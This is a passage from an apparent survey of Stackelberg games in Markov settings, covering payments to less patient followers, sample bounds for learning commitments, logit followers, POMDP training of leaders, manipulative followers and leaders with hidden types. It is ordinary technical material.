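| Shared broadcast channel | 5.93 (209 s) | 5.93 (0.6 s) | 5.93 (0.1 s) |
| Patrolling | 0 (66 s) | 0 (4 s) | 0 (0.1 s) |

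They also tried two older approaches, solving a linear program for every follower policy and solving a single large integer program. Neither finished a three-round game in any of the five cases. The new method is therefore a clear advance for general games. It has no advantage in the last three games, where the players' interests coincide or are opposed, and in the broadcast game it took about 2,000 times as long as backward induction to reach the same value.

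Six rounds is also a short horizon for a discounted game. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the rounds after the sixth can still be worth 5.3, and by Dibangoye and colleagues' formula it takes 44 rounds to bring this down to 0.1. Their approach needs no condition on the payoffs or transitions, but they prove that finding the best policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises is NP-hard, even for a finite number of rounds.

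### Paying a less patient follower

Bahmani and colleagues study games that are zero-sum except that the leader is more patient than the follower. Computing the best commitment in these games is NP-hard. Their proof also uses a reduction from 3SAT, and it still works if the leader's policy can depend on the round number, because play reaches every variable in the same round. They show that the problem becomes much easier if the leader can pay the follower to accept a plan.

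In one example, the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.1. Without payments, the leader gets about 6.6 by mixing its actions so that the follower is willing to enter. With payments, it can propose that the follower enter and then lose 1 in every round from the second onwards. These losses are worth 9 to the leader but cost the follower only 1/9, so the leader pays the follower 1/9 at the start and keeps about 8.89. In general, a single payment at the start is always enough.

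Their algorithm has four steps:

1. It computes what the follower could secure by rejecting the plan, which means solving a zero-sum game with the follower's discount factor.
2. It finds the play that would be best for the leader if the leader chose both players' actions, and breaks ties in the follower's favour. If the follower already does at least as well under this play as by rejecting the plan, the leader pays nothing and the algorithm stops.
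3. It finds how long it could be worth departing from this play to reduce the payment. A departure in round $k$ saves an amount proportional to $\gamma_F^k$ and costs the leader an amount proportional to $\gamma_L^k$. Since $\gamma_F$ is smaller, the saving eventually falls below the cost.
4. It solves a linear program for the rounds before that point.

If $q$ is the largest ratio of saving to cost in any state, the leader needs to plan only about $\ln q / \ln(\gamma_L/\gamma_F)$ rounds separately. With $q = 100$, this is 3 rounds when $\gamma_L = 0.9$ and $\gamma_F = 0.1$, but 49 when $\gamma_L = 0.55$ and $\gamma_F = 0.5$. The result therefore assumes that the two discount factors are not too close.

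Only the first step may take more than polynomial time, and it is a classical problem that researchers do not expect to be NP-hard. On a laptop, the algorithm solved a pursuit game with 209,307 states in 516 seconds for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1. It solved a hallway game with 49,410 states on an eight-by-eight grid in 206 seconds for the same factors, but exceeded the ten-minute limit for 0.55 and 0.5.

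Payments are only part of the reason this method is fast. If the players must use stationary strategies, the problem remains NP-hard even with payments, so the leader must at least be able to count rounds. The follower's choice is also much simpler than in the other models, because it accepts or rejects the whole plan before the first move and can't deviate after accepting. The leader therefore doesn't need threats to keep the follower to the plan. Such threats link the states in the knapsack and 3SAT games. The method suits contracts that a court would enforce on both sides, but not patrols, where an attacker watches and remains free to change its mind.

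## Learning to lead in an unknown game

Most of the methods so far need both players' payoffs and the transition probabilities. A leader who doesn't have them must estimate them from play. Small errors in these estimates usually lower the leader's payoff only slightly, but even a small error can lower it a lot if it leads the leader to expect the wrong reply from the follower.

### A loss that more data cannot rule out

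Bai and colleagues study this problem in a one-round game. The leader announces an action, the follower replies, and each receives a random reward between 0 and 1. During learning, one algorithm controls both players. It can try any pair of actions any number of times, but it observes only noisy rewards. The follower breaks ties against the leader.

Their proof uses two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs after the leader's first action. In the version below, each reward is 1 with the probability shown and 0 otherwise, and the leader's probability is listed first.

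| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1, game A** | 1, 0.505 | 0, 0.495 |
| **Action 1, game B** | 1, 0.495 | 0, 0.505 |
| **Action 2, both games** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

Action 1 gives the leader 1 in game A and 0 in game B, while action 2 gives it 0.5 in both. The leader should choose action 1 in game A and action 2 in game B, and the wrong choice gives it 0.5 less. To tell the games apart, the algorithm has to detect a difference of 0.01 between two success rates near one half. After 1,000 samples, any algorithm still chooses wrongly with probability at least one third in one of the two games. More samples would be enough to distinguish these two games, but the same argument then applies to a pair with a smaller difference. So for every number of samples and every algorithm, there is a game with two actions per player in which, with probability at least one third, the algorithm's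 choice gives the leader at least 0.5 less than the best action.

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy faces the same difficulty. If it cannot tell the games apart and mixes the two actions evenly, it loses 0.25 in both. Approximate Nash equilibria are easier to learn because they only require each player's strategy to be nearly the best for that player, so a follower's reply that is nearly tied for best is acceptable however much it lowers the leader's payoff.

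Bai and colleagues therefore set a weaker target. Let $BR_\varepsilon(a)$ be the set of replies to $a$ that give the follower within $\varepsilon$ of its best payoff, and let $v_\varepsilon(a)$ be the worst of these replies for the leader. The gap is what the leader loses if it must guard against all of them:

$$v_\varepsilon(a) = \min_{b \in BR_\varepsilon(a)} u_L(a,b), \qquad \text{gap}_\varepsilon = \max_a v_0(a) - \max_a v_\varepsilon(a).$$

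In game A, reply 2 is only 0.01 worse for the follower than reply 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ both replies count, so action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 0.5, and the gap is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$ only reply 1 counts, and the gap is zero. In game B the gap is always zero because action 2 is the right choice.

In games where the leader can strengthen the follower's incentive, a mixed strategy can make the gap small. In the running matrix game, playing U slightly less than half the time makes R better than L for the follower by more than $\varepsilon$, and the gap is only $\varepsilon/2$.

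The algorithm tries every pair of actions equally often and averages the rewards. For each leader action, it keeps all replies whose estimated payoff to the follower is within $3\varepsilon/4$ of the highest. It scores the action by the leader's lowest estimated payoff among these replies, and picks the action with the highest score. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon/8$ of the truth, the difference between two estimates is off by at most $\varepsilon/4$. The algorithm therefore keeps every reply whose true payoff to the follower is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best, and none more than $\varepsilon$ below it.

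With $A$ leader actions and $B$ follower actions, the leader can learn a commitment within $\text{gap}_\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ of the best one, with high probability, from about $AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples times a logarithmic factor. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. If the follower's best reply to each leader action beats the next best by more than $\varepsilon$, then $\text{gap}_\varepsilon$ is zero and the leader gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

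The same number of samples is enough for mixed commitments and for a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour, although such a follower requires a different gap. In this case, the leader may overvalue an action. In game B, for example, if reply 1 looks as good for the follower as reply 2, the leader may value action 1 at 1 and then get 0. For mixed commitments, linear programs solve the problem in polynomial time when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Bai and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for a follower who breaks ties against the leader.

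When the leader's single action sets a Markov decision process for the follower, with $S$ states and $H$ steps, the leader needs reliable estimates for all of the follower's near-optimal policies. The follower therefore explores under each leader action without aiming at any particular reward. A linear program then finds the near-optimal policy that is worst for the leader. The number of episodes grows as $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon$ below roughly $1/(H^2S^2)$. With ten states, ten steps, two actions per player and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, this comes to $4 \times 10^{15}$ episodes before constants and logarithms. The bound is polynomial but too large to guide practice.

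In the two games above, learning is easier for a leader who can watch a real follower reply, since announcing action 1 reveals the reply. Earlier work assumed this kind of access, letting the learner ask for the follower's exact best response to any commitment. But such a leader can still miss a reply that is best only against a narrow range of mixtures, like the third action M added to the running game in the previous section.

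### Myopic followers with known rewards

Han Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) by assuming that the leader knows everyone's rewards and must learn only the transitions. The followers are myopic, so their replies to the leader's mixed strategy depend only on known quantities. Errors about the transitions therefore affect only the leader's estimate of its own future payoffs.

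A game lasts $H$ steps, and the players play it $K$ times. Each combination of state and actions has a known list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $f(s,a,b)$, and the transition probabilities are linear in these features with unknown coefficients. Before each episode, the algorithm works backward from the last step and does three things at each step $h$:

1. It uses the earlier episodes to fit a linear prediction $f^\top w_h$ of the leader's value in the next state.
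2. It adds a bonus for combinations that it has rarely tried, which gives the leader's estimated Q-function
$$Q_h(s,a,b) = r_L(s,a,b) + f^\top w_h + \beta\sqrt{f^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} f}.$$
3. It solves the matrix game in each state, using $Q_h$ for the leader and the immediate rewards for the follower.

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records which features have appeared so far. If every combination has its own feature, the bonus for a combination seen $n$ times is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n}$, so after 99 visits it is a tenth of its initial size. The bonus makes the estimates optimistic, so when the leader follows an estimate, it either gets a payoff close to that estimate or collects data that will correct it. The algorithm also caps the predicted future value at the most the leader could still earn.

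Before solving each matrix game, the algorithm rounds $Q_h$ to the nearest member of a fine, finite collection of functions. Rounding is necessary because a tiny change in $Q_h$ can make the leader's best mixture jump. It leaves far fewer policies for the statistical argument to cover.

Zhong and colleagues measure performance by **regret**, the leader's total loss over all episodes compared with its best policy. With high probability, the regret is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. If $d = H = 10$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1 in each of the ten steps, it takes about ten million episodes to bring the average loss down to 1, ignoring constants. A lower bound from single-agent learning shows that the rate can be improved by a factor of at most $\sqrt{dH}$.

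The result relies on the strong assumptions that a central controller chooses all players' actions and that the leader knows the followers' rewards. Zhong and colleagues defend the second by noting that designers often set the rewards themselves, but a police force, for example, doesn't know what an attacker values. With several followers, who play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, the matrix game in each state can be hard to solve, and the analysis assumes access to a solver. With one follower, linear programs can solve it.

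Zhong and colleagues also extend the method to unknown rewards by first estimating them in an exploration phase. The two games above are one-step cases of this extension, so a leader can still predict the wrong reply. To learn from a fixed set of $K$ past episodes, they subtract the bonus instead of adding it, which keeps the leader away from choices with little data. The loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{d^3/K}$ if the data have good coverage of the situations that arise under the best policies, even if they cover nothing else.

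### Followers who choose by a logit rule

A follower who sometimes makes mistakes can be easier to lead than one who never does. Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, study a follower who picks better actions more often but never with certainty. Under this **logit rule**, the probability of action $b$ in state $s$ is

$$\phi(b \mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q_F(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\eta Q_F(s,b')}},$$

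where $Q_F(s,b)$ is the follower's value of $b$ given the leader's policy, and $\eta$ measures how rational the follower is. At $\eta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\eta$ grows it approaches a best response. The rule is also the exact optimum for a follower whose objective includes a bonus for randomising.

The logit rule replaces the jump with a gradual change. In games A and B above, the follower's payoffs from the two replies to action 1 differ by 0.01. The following table lists the probability that the follower picks reply 1, which equals the leader's expected payoff from action 1.

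| Rationality $\eta$ | Game A | Game B | Cost of the wrong choice in either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

At $\eta = 10$ the two games are hard to tell apart, but confusing them has little effect on the leader's expected payoff. In games like these, that payoff changes by at most $\eta/4$ times any error in the difference between the follower's payoffs.

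The leader's best commitment also moves away from the tie. In the running matrix game with $\eta = 10$, if the leader plays U half the time, the follower is indifferent and chooses L half the time, so the leader gets only 1.5. The leader does best by playing U about 32% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.27. At $\eta = 100$, the best commitment plays U 47% of the time and yields 2.47, close to the 2.5 the leader would get from a perfectly rational follower that breaks ties in the leader's favor.

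In Chen, Wang and Yang's setting, the leader sees the states, its own rewards and both players' actions, but never the follower's rewards. It infers them from the follower's choices. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of R against L equals $\eta$ times the difference between their payoffs. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and the follower picks R 88% of the time when the leader plays U with probability 0.4. The log odds are about 2, so R's expected payoff is 0.2 higher than L's. When the leader plays U with probability 0.6, the follower picks R 12% of the time, so R's expected payoff is 0.2 lower. Solving for the payoff differences shows that L is better by 1 against U and R is better by 1 against D, which matches the payoff table.

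A single leader mixture would give only one equation. Chen and colleagues warn that data from a single leader policy can fail to identify the follower's behaviour even if the data include every state and action. The leader can learn only differences between payoffs from the follower's choices, but these are enough to predict a myopic follower.

Their online algorithm keeps every model of the follower's rewards that explains its past choices nearly as well as the best-fitting model. Among these it picks the model and policy that promise the leader the most. For a myopic follower, with rewards and transitions linear in $d$ features, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

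$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K} \;+\; (1+\eta M)\,H^2 d\sqrt{K} \;+\; e^{4\eta M}(1+\eta M)^3 H^2 d^2 \log K,$$

where $M$ bounds the size of the follower's values. The first term is the same as in Zhong and colleagues' bound and comes from learning the leader's own values. The other two are the cost of learning the follower's replies. The last term grows only logarithmically with $K$, but its constant is exponential in the follower's rationality. With $M = 1$, the factor $e^{4\eta M}$ is about 55 at $\eta = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{17}$ at $\eta = 10$. A version that is easier to compute uses only the best-fitting model, and the exponential factor then also multiplies the $\sqrt{K}$ term.

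Large constants are plausible because a nearly rational follower's choices reveal little about how strongly it prefers one action to another. At $\eta = 10$, the follower picks an action that is worse than its best action by 1 only about once in 22,000 rounds.

The method also works for a farsighted follower, whose choices depend on the transitions and on all its later rewards. The regret still grows as $\sqrt{K}$, but the exponential constant on the logarithmic term now also depends on the length of the game. The leader must know some fixed weighted sum of the follower's rewards over its actions, such as their average. This is because adding 1 to all of the follower's rewards in a state doesn't change its choice there, but gives it more reason to reach that state and so changes its earlier choices. The algorithm has to search over all policies and all plausible models at once, and Chen and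 colleagues claim efficient computation only for the myopic, linear case.

### How far guarantees reach for farsighted followers

Later results relax some of these conditions and add others, and *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2024, Vinzenz Thoma and colleagues studied a setting in which the leader sets the parameters of the followers' decision process and the followers get a bonus for randomising. Their gradient method converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the leader's policy brings a first-order gain. Such a point can be far from the best commitment, as happens in the centipede game with methods that improve a policy in small steps.

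In 2025, Zeng and colleagues gave finite-sample guarantees for a leader facing an infinite population of identical followers. The guarantees are again for reaching a stationary point, and they require a condition on how the players' gradients align. Frankel and colleagues, also in 2025, let the followers keep learning while the leader changes its decisions. They bound the distance to a global Stackelberg equilibrium, but they require the followers' game to be smooth and the leader's objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves towards a single optimum. These conditions exclude a leader's payoff that jumps when the follower switches replies.

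Kudo and Akimoto's policy iteration handles a farsighted follower exactly, but only when the game is known. None of the results in the review bounds how far a leader is from the best commitment when the leader acts throughout an unknown game against one farsighted follower who never errs. The closest results are Bai and colleagues' bound for a leader who acts once and Chen, Wang and Yang's bound for a logit follower.

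### Training the follower inside the leader's problem

For larger games, researchers train neural networks in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the follower learns to respond to the leader's current policy. In the outer loop, the leader changes its policy and the follower responds again. These methods look for the best complete policy for the leader to commit to, whereas bi-level actor-critic solves one state at a time.

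*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives two conditions for learning to lead successfully. The follower must reach its best response to each leader policy, and the leader must be rewarded only for play against that response. Several earlier methods break one of these conditions. The AI Economist, which learns tax policies, does not train its simulated citizens to convergence, and the "good shepherd" method of Balaguer and colleagues counts rewards the leader receives while the followers are still learning.

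The leader's own learning can also fail. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that in some games, standard methods, including Q-learning, cannot find the leader's best policy if the follower immediately switches to its best response. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a leader can make the follower cooperate by threatening to punish defection. If the follower always cooperates, the leader never reaches the state where it would have to punish, so it gets no feedback on its threat. In their counterexample, whenever the leader reaches that state, by exploring or under a worse policy, the feedback moves its policy away from the threat.

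One solution is to make the follower's learning part of the leader's game. Each episode starts with a response phase, in which the follower's algorithm queries the leader about what it would do in various situations. The leader earns no reward for its answers. The follower's policy is then fixed, and the players play the game once for real rewards. For the leader, the whole episode is a **partially observable Markov decision process** (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker does not see the full state. The hidden part of the state is what the follower has learned so far. A leader's threat can now affect what the follower learns during the response phase, even if play never reaches the situation in which the threat would apply.

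*Stackelberg POMDP* proves that every leader policy has the same expected payoff in the POMDP as in the original game, so the best policy in the POMDP is the best commitment. The leader must respond the same way to the same game history in both phases, because otherwise it could promise one policy during the questions and play another afterwards. The theorem also covers several followers, private information, and followers whose learning procedure never reaches an equilibrium, in which case the commitment is the best one against that procedure.

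Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that a leader who learns only from the rewarded phase can change its policy in the wrong direction. For example, in the logit version of the running game with $\eta = 10$ and U played 40% of the time, the leader would gain by playing U less, because the follower would then choose R more often. But for any fixed reply, U gives the leader 1 more than D, so a leader who ignores its effect on the reply plays U more.

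The theorem is about the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it. In practice, the leaders learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a neural network's policy in small steps.

#### One follower for many leaders

Training a follower from scratch for every leader policy is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one follower against many random leader policies. In each episode, the follower receives the leader's answers to a fixed list of questions and learns to respond to the policy they describe. They then freeze the follower and train the leader against it.

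They tested the method on 12 symmetric two-action matrix games, each repeated for ten rounds. Both players remember only the previous round, so there are five situations to ask about, which are the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The leader's payoff was at or very near the best possible in all 12 games after about 50,000 steps of play, including the follower's training. An earlier method with a Q-learning follower needed at least 500,000 steps when it converged, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the optimum after two million. The good shepherd method reached similar payoffs, but Balaguer and colleagues report them only at 1.28 billion steps, so it may have converged much earlier. The games are small enough that one could check all $2^5 = 32$ policies of a leader who does not randomise.

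A harder test used two players of the Atari game *Space Invaders* who can fire only if they have a bullet. The seller receives the bullets and earns 0.1 for each alien it hits, while the buyer earns 1. They can trade bullets at prices of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A seller who leads should refuse to sell a bullet for much less than it is worth to the buyer, and a buyer who leads should refuse to pay much more than it is worth to the seller. The method learned both outcomes, with the leader taking most of the gains from trade each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later repeated the experiment with continuous prices, and prices and payoffs again shifted in the leader's favour.

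#### Selling an item and policing prices

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also applied the POMDP construction to an auction-like problem. A seller wants to sell one item to whichever of two buyers values it more, but the buyers' values are private. Each buyer first sends one of two messages, and the seller then offers the item to one buyer at a time at prices that depend on the messages. The buyers learn which messages to send by a no-regret method, which gradually favours messages that have led to better outcomes for them. The table lists the item's expected value to whoever receives it, with results from 25 runs per row.

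| Possible values per buyer | Highest possible | Best mechanism without messages | Learned mechanism, best checkpoint | Final mechanisms that reach the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.690 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.694 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0% |

The learned mechanisms beat the best mechanism without messages in every row. The comparison slightly favors them, since it uses the best checkpoint of each run rather than the last.

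In the second application, an online platform decides which of two sellers to show to customers. The sellers set prices by Q-learning, which can settle on high, collusive prices. Their production cost is either 1.0 or 1.5, and the platform doesn't know which. The platform commits to a rule that sets a price ceiling for each pair of posted prices, and it shows only the sellers priced at or below that ceiling. It aims to raise consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay.

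| Rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |
| Best fixed price ceiling | 0.643 |
| Learned by PPO, average of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Hand-designed rule that rewards undercutting within limits | 0.736 |
| Learned by PPO, median run | 0.743 |

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4%, but five of the 25 runs did worse. The hand-designed rule, which has only two parameters, beat the learned average. The best learned rules did better still, at 0.755, because they steered the sellers' learning more reliably towards a low price when costs were low. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether this advantage would hold if the sellers learned differently.

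### A follower that lies to the learner

All of these learners assume that the follower's behaviour reflects its true payoffs. A follower who knows both players' payoffs can gain by acting as if its own were different, as the false report in the running game showed. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* proves that the follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs in advance, because it can learn them by reporting a series of false payoffs and observing how the leader commits.

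Suppose the follower in the running game knows only its own payoffs. It first reports payoffs that make L better than R whatever the leader does. The leader plays U, so the follower learns that U is the leader's best action against L. The follower then makes the false report from the earlier example, under which R ties with L if the leader plays D and is worse than L if the leader plays U. The leader commits to D, so the follower learns that the leader prefers (D, R) to any outcome in which the follower plays L. This report is also the follower's best lie, because no outcome of the game gives it a higher payoff than (D, R).

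Chen and colleagues show how to extend such comparisons to any matrix game. The follower finds the false payoffs that benefit it most, using a number of reports polynomial in the size of the game. They assume that the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower, as an online platform might when one person opens many accounts. The follower also keeps acting according to its reported payoffs, so the leader is unlikely to notice.

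Jiarui Gan and colleagues had already shown that finding the leader's best defence is NP-hard, even approximately. They also showed that in security games, under mild assumptions, the attacker's best lie makes the game look zero-sum, so the defender gets only what it could guarantee against a hostile opponent. A leader who doesn't discount the future can do better against a follower who does, and in 2022 Nika Haghtalab and colleagues designed learning methods for this case. A lie now benefits the follower only by changing the leader's later commitments, so a leader who reacts slowly to what it observes can make honest replies the follower's better choice.

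## When there are several types of leader

Every method so far assumes that the leader makes one commitment, that the follower knows it, and that it serves one set of payoffs. This holds even for the follower in the previous section that trained against many leader policies, because it finds out which policy it faces before it plays. These assumptions do not all hold when the follower cannot tell which of several possible leaders it faces, when several leaders commit at once, or when the lead passes between the players from state to state.

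### A leader the follower cannot identify

Suppose the follower in the running matrix game faces one of two types of leader. With probability 0.2 the leader is *rigid* and always plays U. Otherwise it is *flexible* and can commit to any mixture. The follower knows how often each type appears and what each one does, but not which type it is facing. For example, an attacker may have watched two patrol teams for months but not know which team is on duty tonight.

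If the flexible leader keeps its even mixture, the follower faces U with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The follower's best reply is then L, and the flexible leader earns 0.5 instead of 2.5. For the follower to play R, the flexible leader must play U with a probability $q$ that satisfies $0.2 + 0.8q \le 0.5$, so $q$ can be at most 0.375. The flexible leader does best at $q = 0.375$, where it earns 2.375. A rigid leader with the same payoffs earns 3, because it always plays U while the flexible leader plays U rarely enough to keep the follower on R.

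If the rigid type has probability $\mu$, the flexible leader can play U with probability at most $(0.5-\mu)/(1-\mu)$.

| Probability of the rigid type | Flexible leader's best probability of U | Follower's reply | Flexible leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | R | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | R | 2.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | R | 2.167 |
| 0.5 | 0 | R | 2 |
| above 0.5 | 1 | L | 1 |

Once the rigid type is more likely than not, even a flexible leader that always plays D cannot make R worthwhile for the follower, so the flexible leader plays U instead. A hidden type can also help the flexible leader. If the rigid leader always played D, the flexible one could play U with probability 0.625 and earn 2.625.

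The flexible leader would lose nothing if it could publish a binding commitment under its own name. A follower who saw a binding commitment to mix evenly would know that it wasn't facing the rigid type, and would play R. Hidden types therefore matter when the follower can't check whose commitment applies, or when the leader's type changes the follower's own payoffs.

### Committing before or after learning the type

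A leader that commits before it learns its type still fits the single-leader model. It chooses one rule, which gives a mixture $x^\theta$ for each type $\theta$, and the follower knows the rule but not the type. In a one-round game, the leader can again solve one linear program for each follower action $b$:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\sum_a x^\theta_a\, u_L^\theta(a,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\theta \mu(\theta) \sum_a x^\theta_a \big[u_F(a,b) - u_F(a,b')\big] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } b'.$$

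Here $\mu(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$, and the constraints concern only the average of the types' mixtures.

For example, let an *ordinary* type have the leader's usual payoffs, and let an equally likely *eager* type gain 3 from playing U instead of D, where the ordinary type gains 1. The eager type gets 3 at UL, 5 at UR, 0 at DL and 2 at DR. The follower plays R as long as the overall probability of U is at most one half. Since the eager type gains more from U, the leader does best if the eager type always plays U and the ordinary type always plays D. The leader's expected payoff is then $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5$, compared with 3 if both types played U and D with equal probability.

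The types would abandon this rule if each could commit for itself. The ordinary type earns 2 under the rule, but 2.5 if it publishes a binding even mixture. The follower then infers that any leader still using the old rule is eager and will play U, so it answers with L. The eager type then earns 3, but would earn 3.5 by also committing to an even mixture. One type's commitment changes what the follower believes about the other, and no single maximisation over the leader's policies captures this.

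In a Markov game, the leader that commits early faces the same kind of problem, but a larger one, because its type becomes a part of the state that the follower doesn't see. The follower no longer faces an ordinary Markov decision process, since its best reply depends on the evidence that the leader's past actions give about the leader's type. Bošanský and colleagues point out that chance moves or imperfect information make the best commitment NP-hard to compute in sequential games, and a hidden type introduces both. Their approximation method for game trees with chance moves assumes that both players see everything, so it doesn't cover hidden types.

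### The informed principal

Economists call a leader that already knows its type an "informed principal". The principal commits to a mechanism, a set of rules under which the other players, called agents, will act. In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Myerson (1983) described the principal's dilemma: it must choose the same mechanism whatever it knows to conceal its information, but that information may affect which mechanism it prefers.

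His answer starts from the principle of inscrutability, by which one can assume that all types of principal propose the same mechanism. If two types would have proposed different mechanisms, they could instead both propose a larger one that lets the principal choose between the two later, so the proposal itself reveals nothing about the principal's type. This simplifies the search for a solution, but the chosen mechanism must still be one that no type wants to abandon. The rule above, in which the ordinary type always plays D, does not meet this condition.

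The principle can fail when a principal's proposal would replace an existing game that the players would otherwise keep playing. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) finds that such a principal may strictly gain by signalling through the proposal, but that the principle holds again if the players can use the release of information as a punishment.

The difficulty is greatest when the leader's type affects the follower's payoff. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, give the example of a seller who knows the quality of her goods and offers a warranty. Buyers may pay more because they value the warranty and because the offer leads them to believe that the quality is high. Her offer therefore changes the buyers' incentives, so she can't treat those incentives as fixed constraints when she optimises.

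They work out the effect in a model of hiring, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973. A worker knows whether her productivity $\theta$ is low or high, and she proposes a contract to an employer, with a wage $w$ and a task level $e$. She gets $w - e/\theta$, so the task costs a productive worker less, and the employer gets $\theta - w$, so the task is worth nothing to him. Let the two productivities be 1 and 2. Two outcomes matter:

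- The types separate. The low type takes a wage of 1 and no task. The high type takes a wage of 2 and a task level of 1, which is just enough to stop the low type from copying her. They earn 1 and 1.5.
- The types pool. Both ask for no task and a wage equal to average productivity. If a share $b$ of workers is highly productive, both earn $1 + b$.

Mylovanov and Tröger's solution selects whichever outcome the high type prefers. With these numbers, the types separate if fewer than half of the workers are highly productive, and pool if more than half are. When the share is 0.2, the low type would rather pool and earn 1.2, but the high type can prove that she is highly productive and earn 1.5. The best commitment therefore depends on the employer's initial belief, even though neither type's payoff function does.

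A solution concept has to specify what the follower would believe after an unexpected proposal. If any belief is allowed, a principal can be stuck with a bad mechanism merely because the agents would think the worst of every alternative. Mylovanov and Tröger limit this by defining which deviations are credible. A credible deviation comes with a belief that puts no weight on types that would lose from it and keeps the relative odds among the types that strictly gain. Their neo-optimum is a set of payoffs, one for each type, that the principal can achieve under the initial belief and that gives every type at least as much as some limit of payoffs that no credible deviation can upset. They prove that Myerson's solution, the neutral optimum, is always a neo-optimum, so a neo-optimum exists in all the problems he considered. In *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*, Mylovanov and Tröger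 (2026) prove that the neutral optimum also satisfies a stronger condition of this kind when the principal's information concerns only the principal's own goals.

Private information doesn't always make the leader worse off. Mylovanov and Tröger, in a paper also called *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, show that if types are independent, each player's information concerns only its own payoffs, and the players can transfer utility, an informed principal can still obtain the contract that would have been best for her before she learned her type. The ordinary and eager leaders satisfy the first two conditions, but their game doesn't allow payments.

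### Beliefs as part of the state

The informed-principal models have one proposal and one round of consequences. In a Markov game, every action that the leader takes is further evidence about its type. If the follower assigns probability $\mu(\theta)$ to type $\theta$, and that type plays $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \theta)$, Bayes' rule gives the follower's belief after it sees $a$:

$$\mu'(\theta) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,\pi(a \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,\pi(a \mid \theta')}.$$

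Let the follower play the running game twice against the same leader, which is rigid with probability 0.2. In the first round, the flexible leader plays U with probability 0.375. If the follower then sees D, it knows that the leader is flexible, and the even mixture brings 2.5 in the second round. If it sees U, it raises its estimate for the rigid type to $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and the flexible leader can get only 2.167. The flexible leader's total is

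$$2.375 + 0.625 \times 2.5 + 0.375 \times 2.167 = 4.75.$$

The leader could also reveal its type at once by always playing D in the first round. It would get 2 and then 2.5, a total of 4.5, so here it would lose more than it would gain by revealing its type for certain.

*Stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm. The leader and the follower both have private types, which may change over time, and both see all past actions. A player's own type gives it no information about its opponent's type beyond what those actions reveal. Both players can therefore use the past actions to compute the same beliefs about the leader's type and the follower's type. These beliefs, together with each player's own current type, serve as the state.

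The algorithm has a backward pass and a forward pass. The backward pass works back from the last round and covers every pair of beliefs. For each pair, it looks for a prescription for each player, which is a rule that assigns a mixture of actions to each type. The follower's prescription must be a best reply to the leader's, and the leader's must be best given how the follower will reply. The calculation includes the effect of the prescriptions on the next round's beliefs. The forward pass starts from the initial beliefs, applies the prescriptions, and updates the beliefs after each round.

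This greatly reduces the number of situations that a strategy must cover. With two actions and two types for each player, a player in the tenth round could have seen any of $4^9 \times 2^{10}$ histories, about 268 million. With beliefs as the state, a grid of 101 values for each belief gives 10,201 pairs per round, however long the game. Vasal describes the improvement as a reduction from double exponential to linear in the number of rounds. However, the grid grows quickly with the number of types, and how much computation it takes to solve the problem at each pair of beliefs remains an open question.

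Another limit of the leader's part of the method is that a solution may not exist when there are several leader types. Vasal requires a solution at each pair of beliefs "if it exists", and a solution must be a single prescription that is best for every leader type at once. In the game with an ordinary and an eager leader, the ordinary type gets its highest payoff, 3, when it plays U and the eager type plays D. The eager type gets its highest payoff, 5, when it plays U and the ordinary type plays D. No prescription is best for both, so even one round of this game has no solution in Vasal's sense.

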